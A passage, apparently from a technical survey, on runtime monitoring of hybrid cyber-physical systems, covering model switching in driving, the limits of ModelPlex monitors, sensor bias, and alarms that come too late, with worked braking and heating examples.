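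Biglari and Denil built a decision tree by hand that selects a suitable model for the observed context. In their simulations, the car changed lanes when no indicator was blinking and stayed in its lane when the car ahead signalled, which shows that the choice of model can change the decision. They reported no computing times or prediction errors, although the purpose of switching was to save computation without losing too much accuracy. Their published procedure also runs both of the simpler models and compares the resulting decisions, which would save no computation if the car did it at every step. They refer to their earlier work for how to establish in advance where the model that needs less computation is good enough.

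The paper assumes that all the models are already valid in their own contexts. Their validity frames include the turn indicator but not the road or the weather, which the paper mentions as possible additions. If a driver changes lanes without signalling, the system keeps using a model that assumes everyone stays in lane.

### What monitors miss

A monitor cannot check a variable that nobody measures. In its basic form, a ModelPlex monitor needs a measurement of every variable that the model changes. An assembled model of a hospital has many variables that no sensor measures, such as how tired the nurses are.

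*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to inaccurate sensors and actuators. The monitor infers what it cannot observe from the variables it can. For example, it could infer that a road is slippery because the car slows down less than expected when braking. This works only if the hidden condition affects something the system measures. If low voltage slowly damages a heat pump's motor while the indoor temperature stays normal, a monitor with only a thermometer will not detect the damage.

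Sensor readings can also be wrong but still agree with the model. Suppose the drone that overestimated its distance from the wall by 20 mm moves 5 mm closer. Its reading drops from 210 to 205 mm while the true distance drops from 190 to 185 mm. The change agrees with the model, so a monitor that relies on the sensor accepts it. The monitor could react only if someone had declared that the reading might be off by 20 mm.

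### Alarms that come too late

An alarm helps only if the system can still do something safe. A monitor can replace an unsafe command before it takes effect, but it can detect an error in the model only from measurements of what has already happened. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback controller keeps the system safe if it takes over as soon as the system starts to deviate from the model. However, the monitor may not detect the deviation until the next measurement.

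Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and its model predicts that it can brake at 6 metres per second squared, which would stop it in 75 metres. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 150 metres. A monitor that compares predicted with measured braking can detect this only once the car brakes. If the car begins to brake 75 metres from an obstacle, it will hit it at about 21 metres per second, however quickly the monitor responds. To be safe, the car has to keep a distance of 150 metres whenever the road might be wet. The prediction monitor would enforce this distance if its permitted deviation included poor braking.

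Slower systems leave more time to respond. The heated house in the earlier example took 4.7 hours to cool from 20 to 18 °C, which is long enough to switch on another heater. But that heater must not depend on the same weak electricity supply, or it could fail for the same reason as the first, as Ariane 5's backup navigation unit did.
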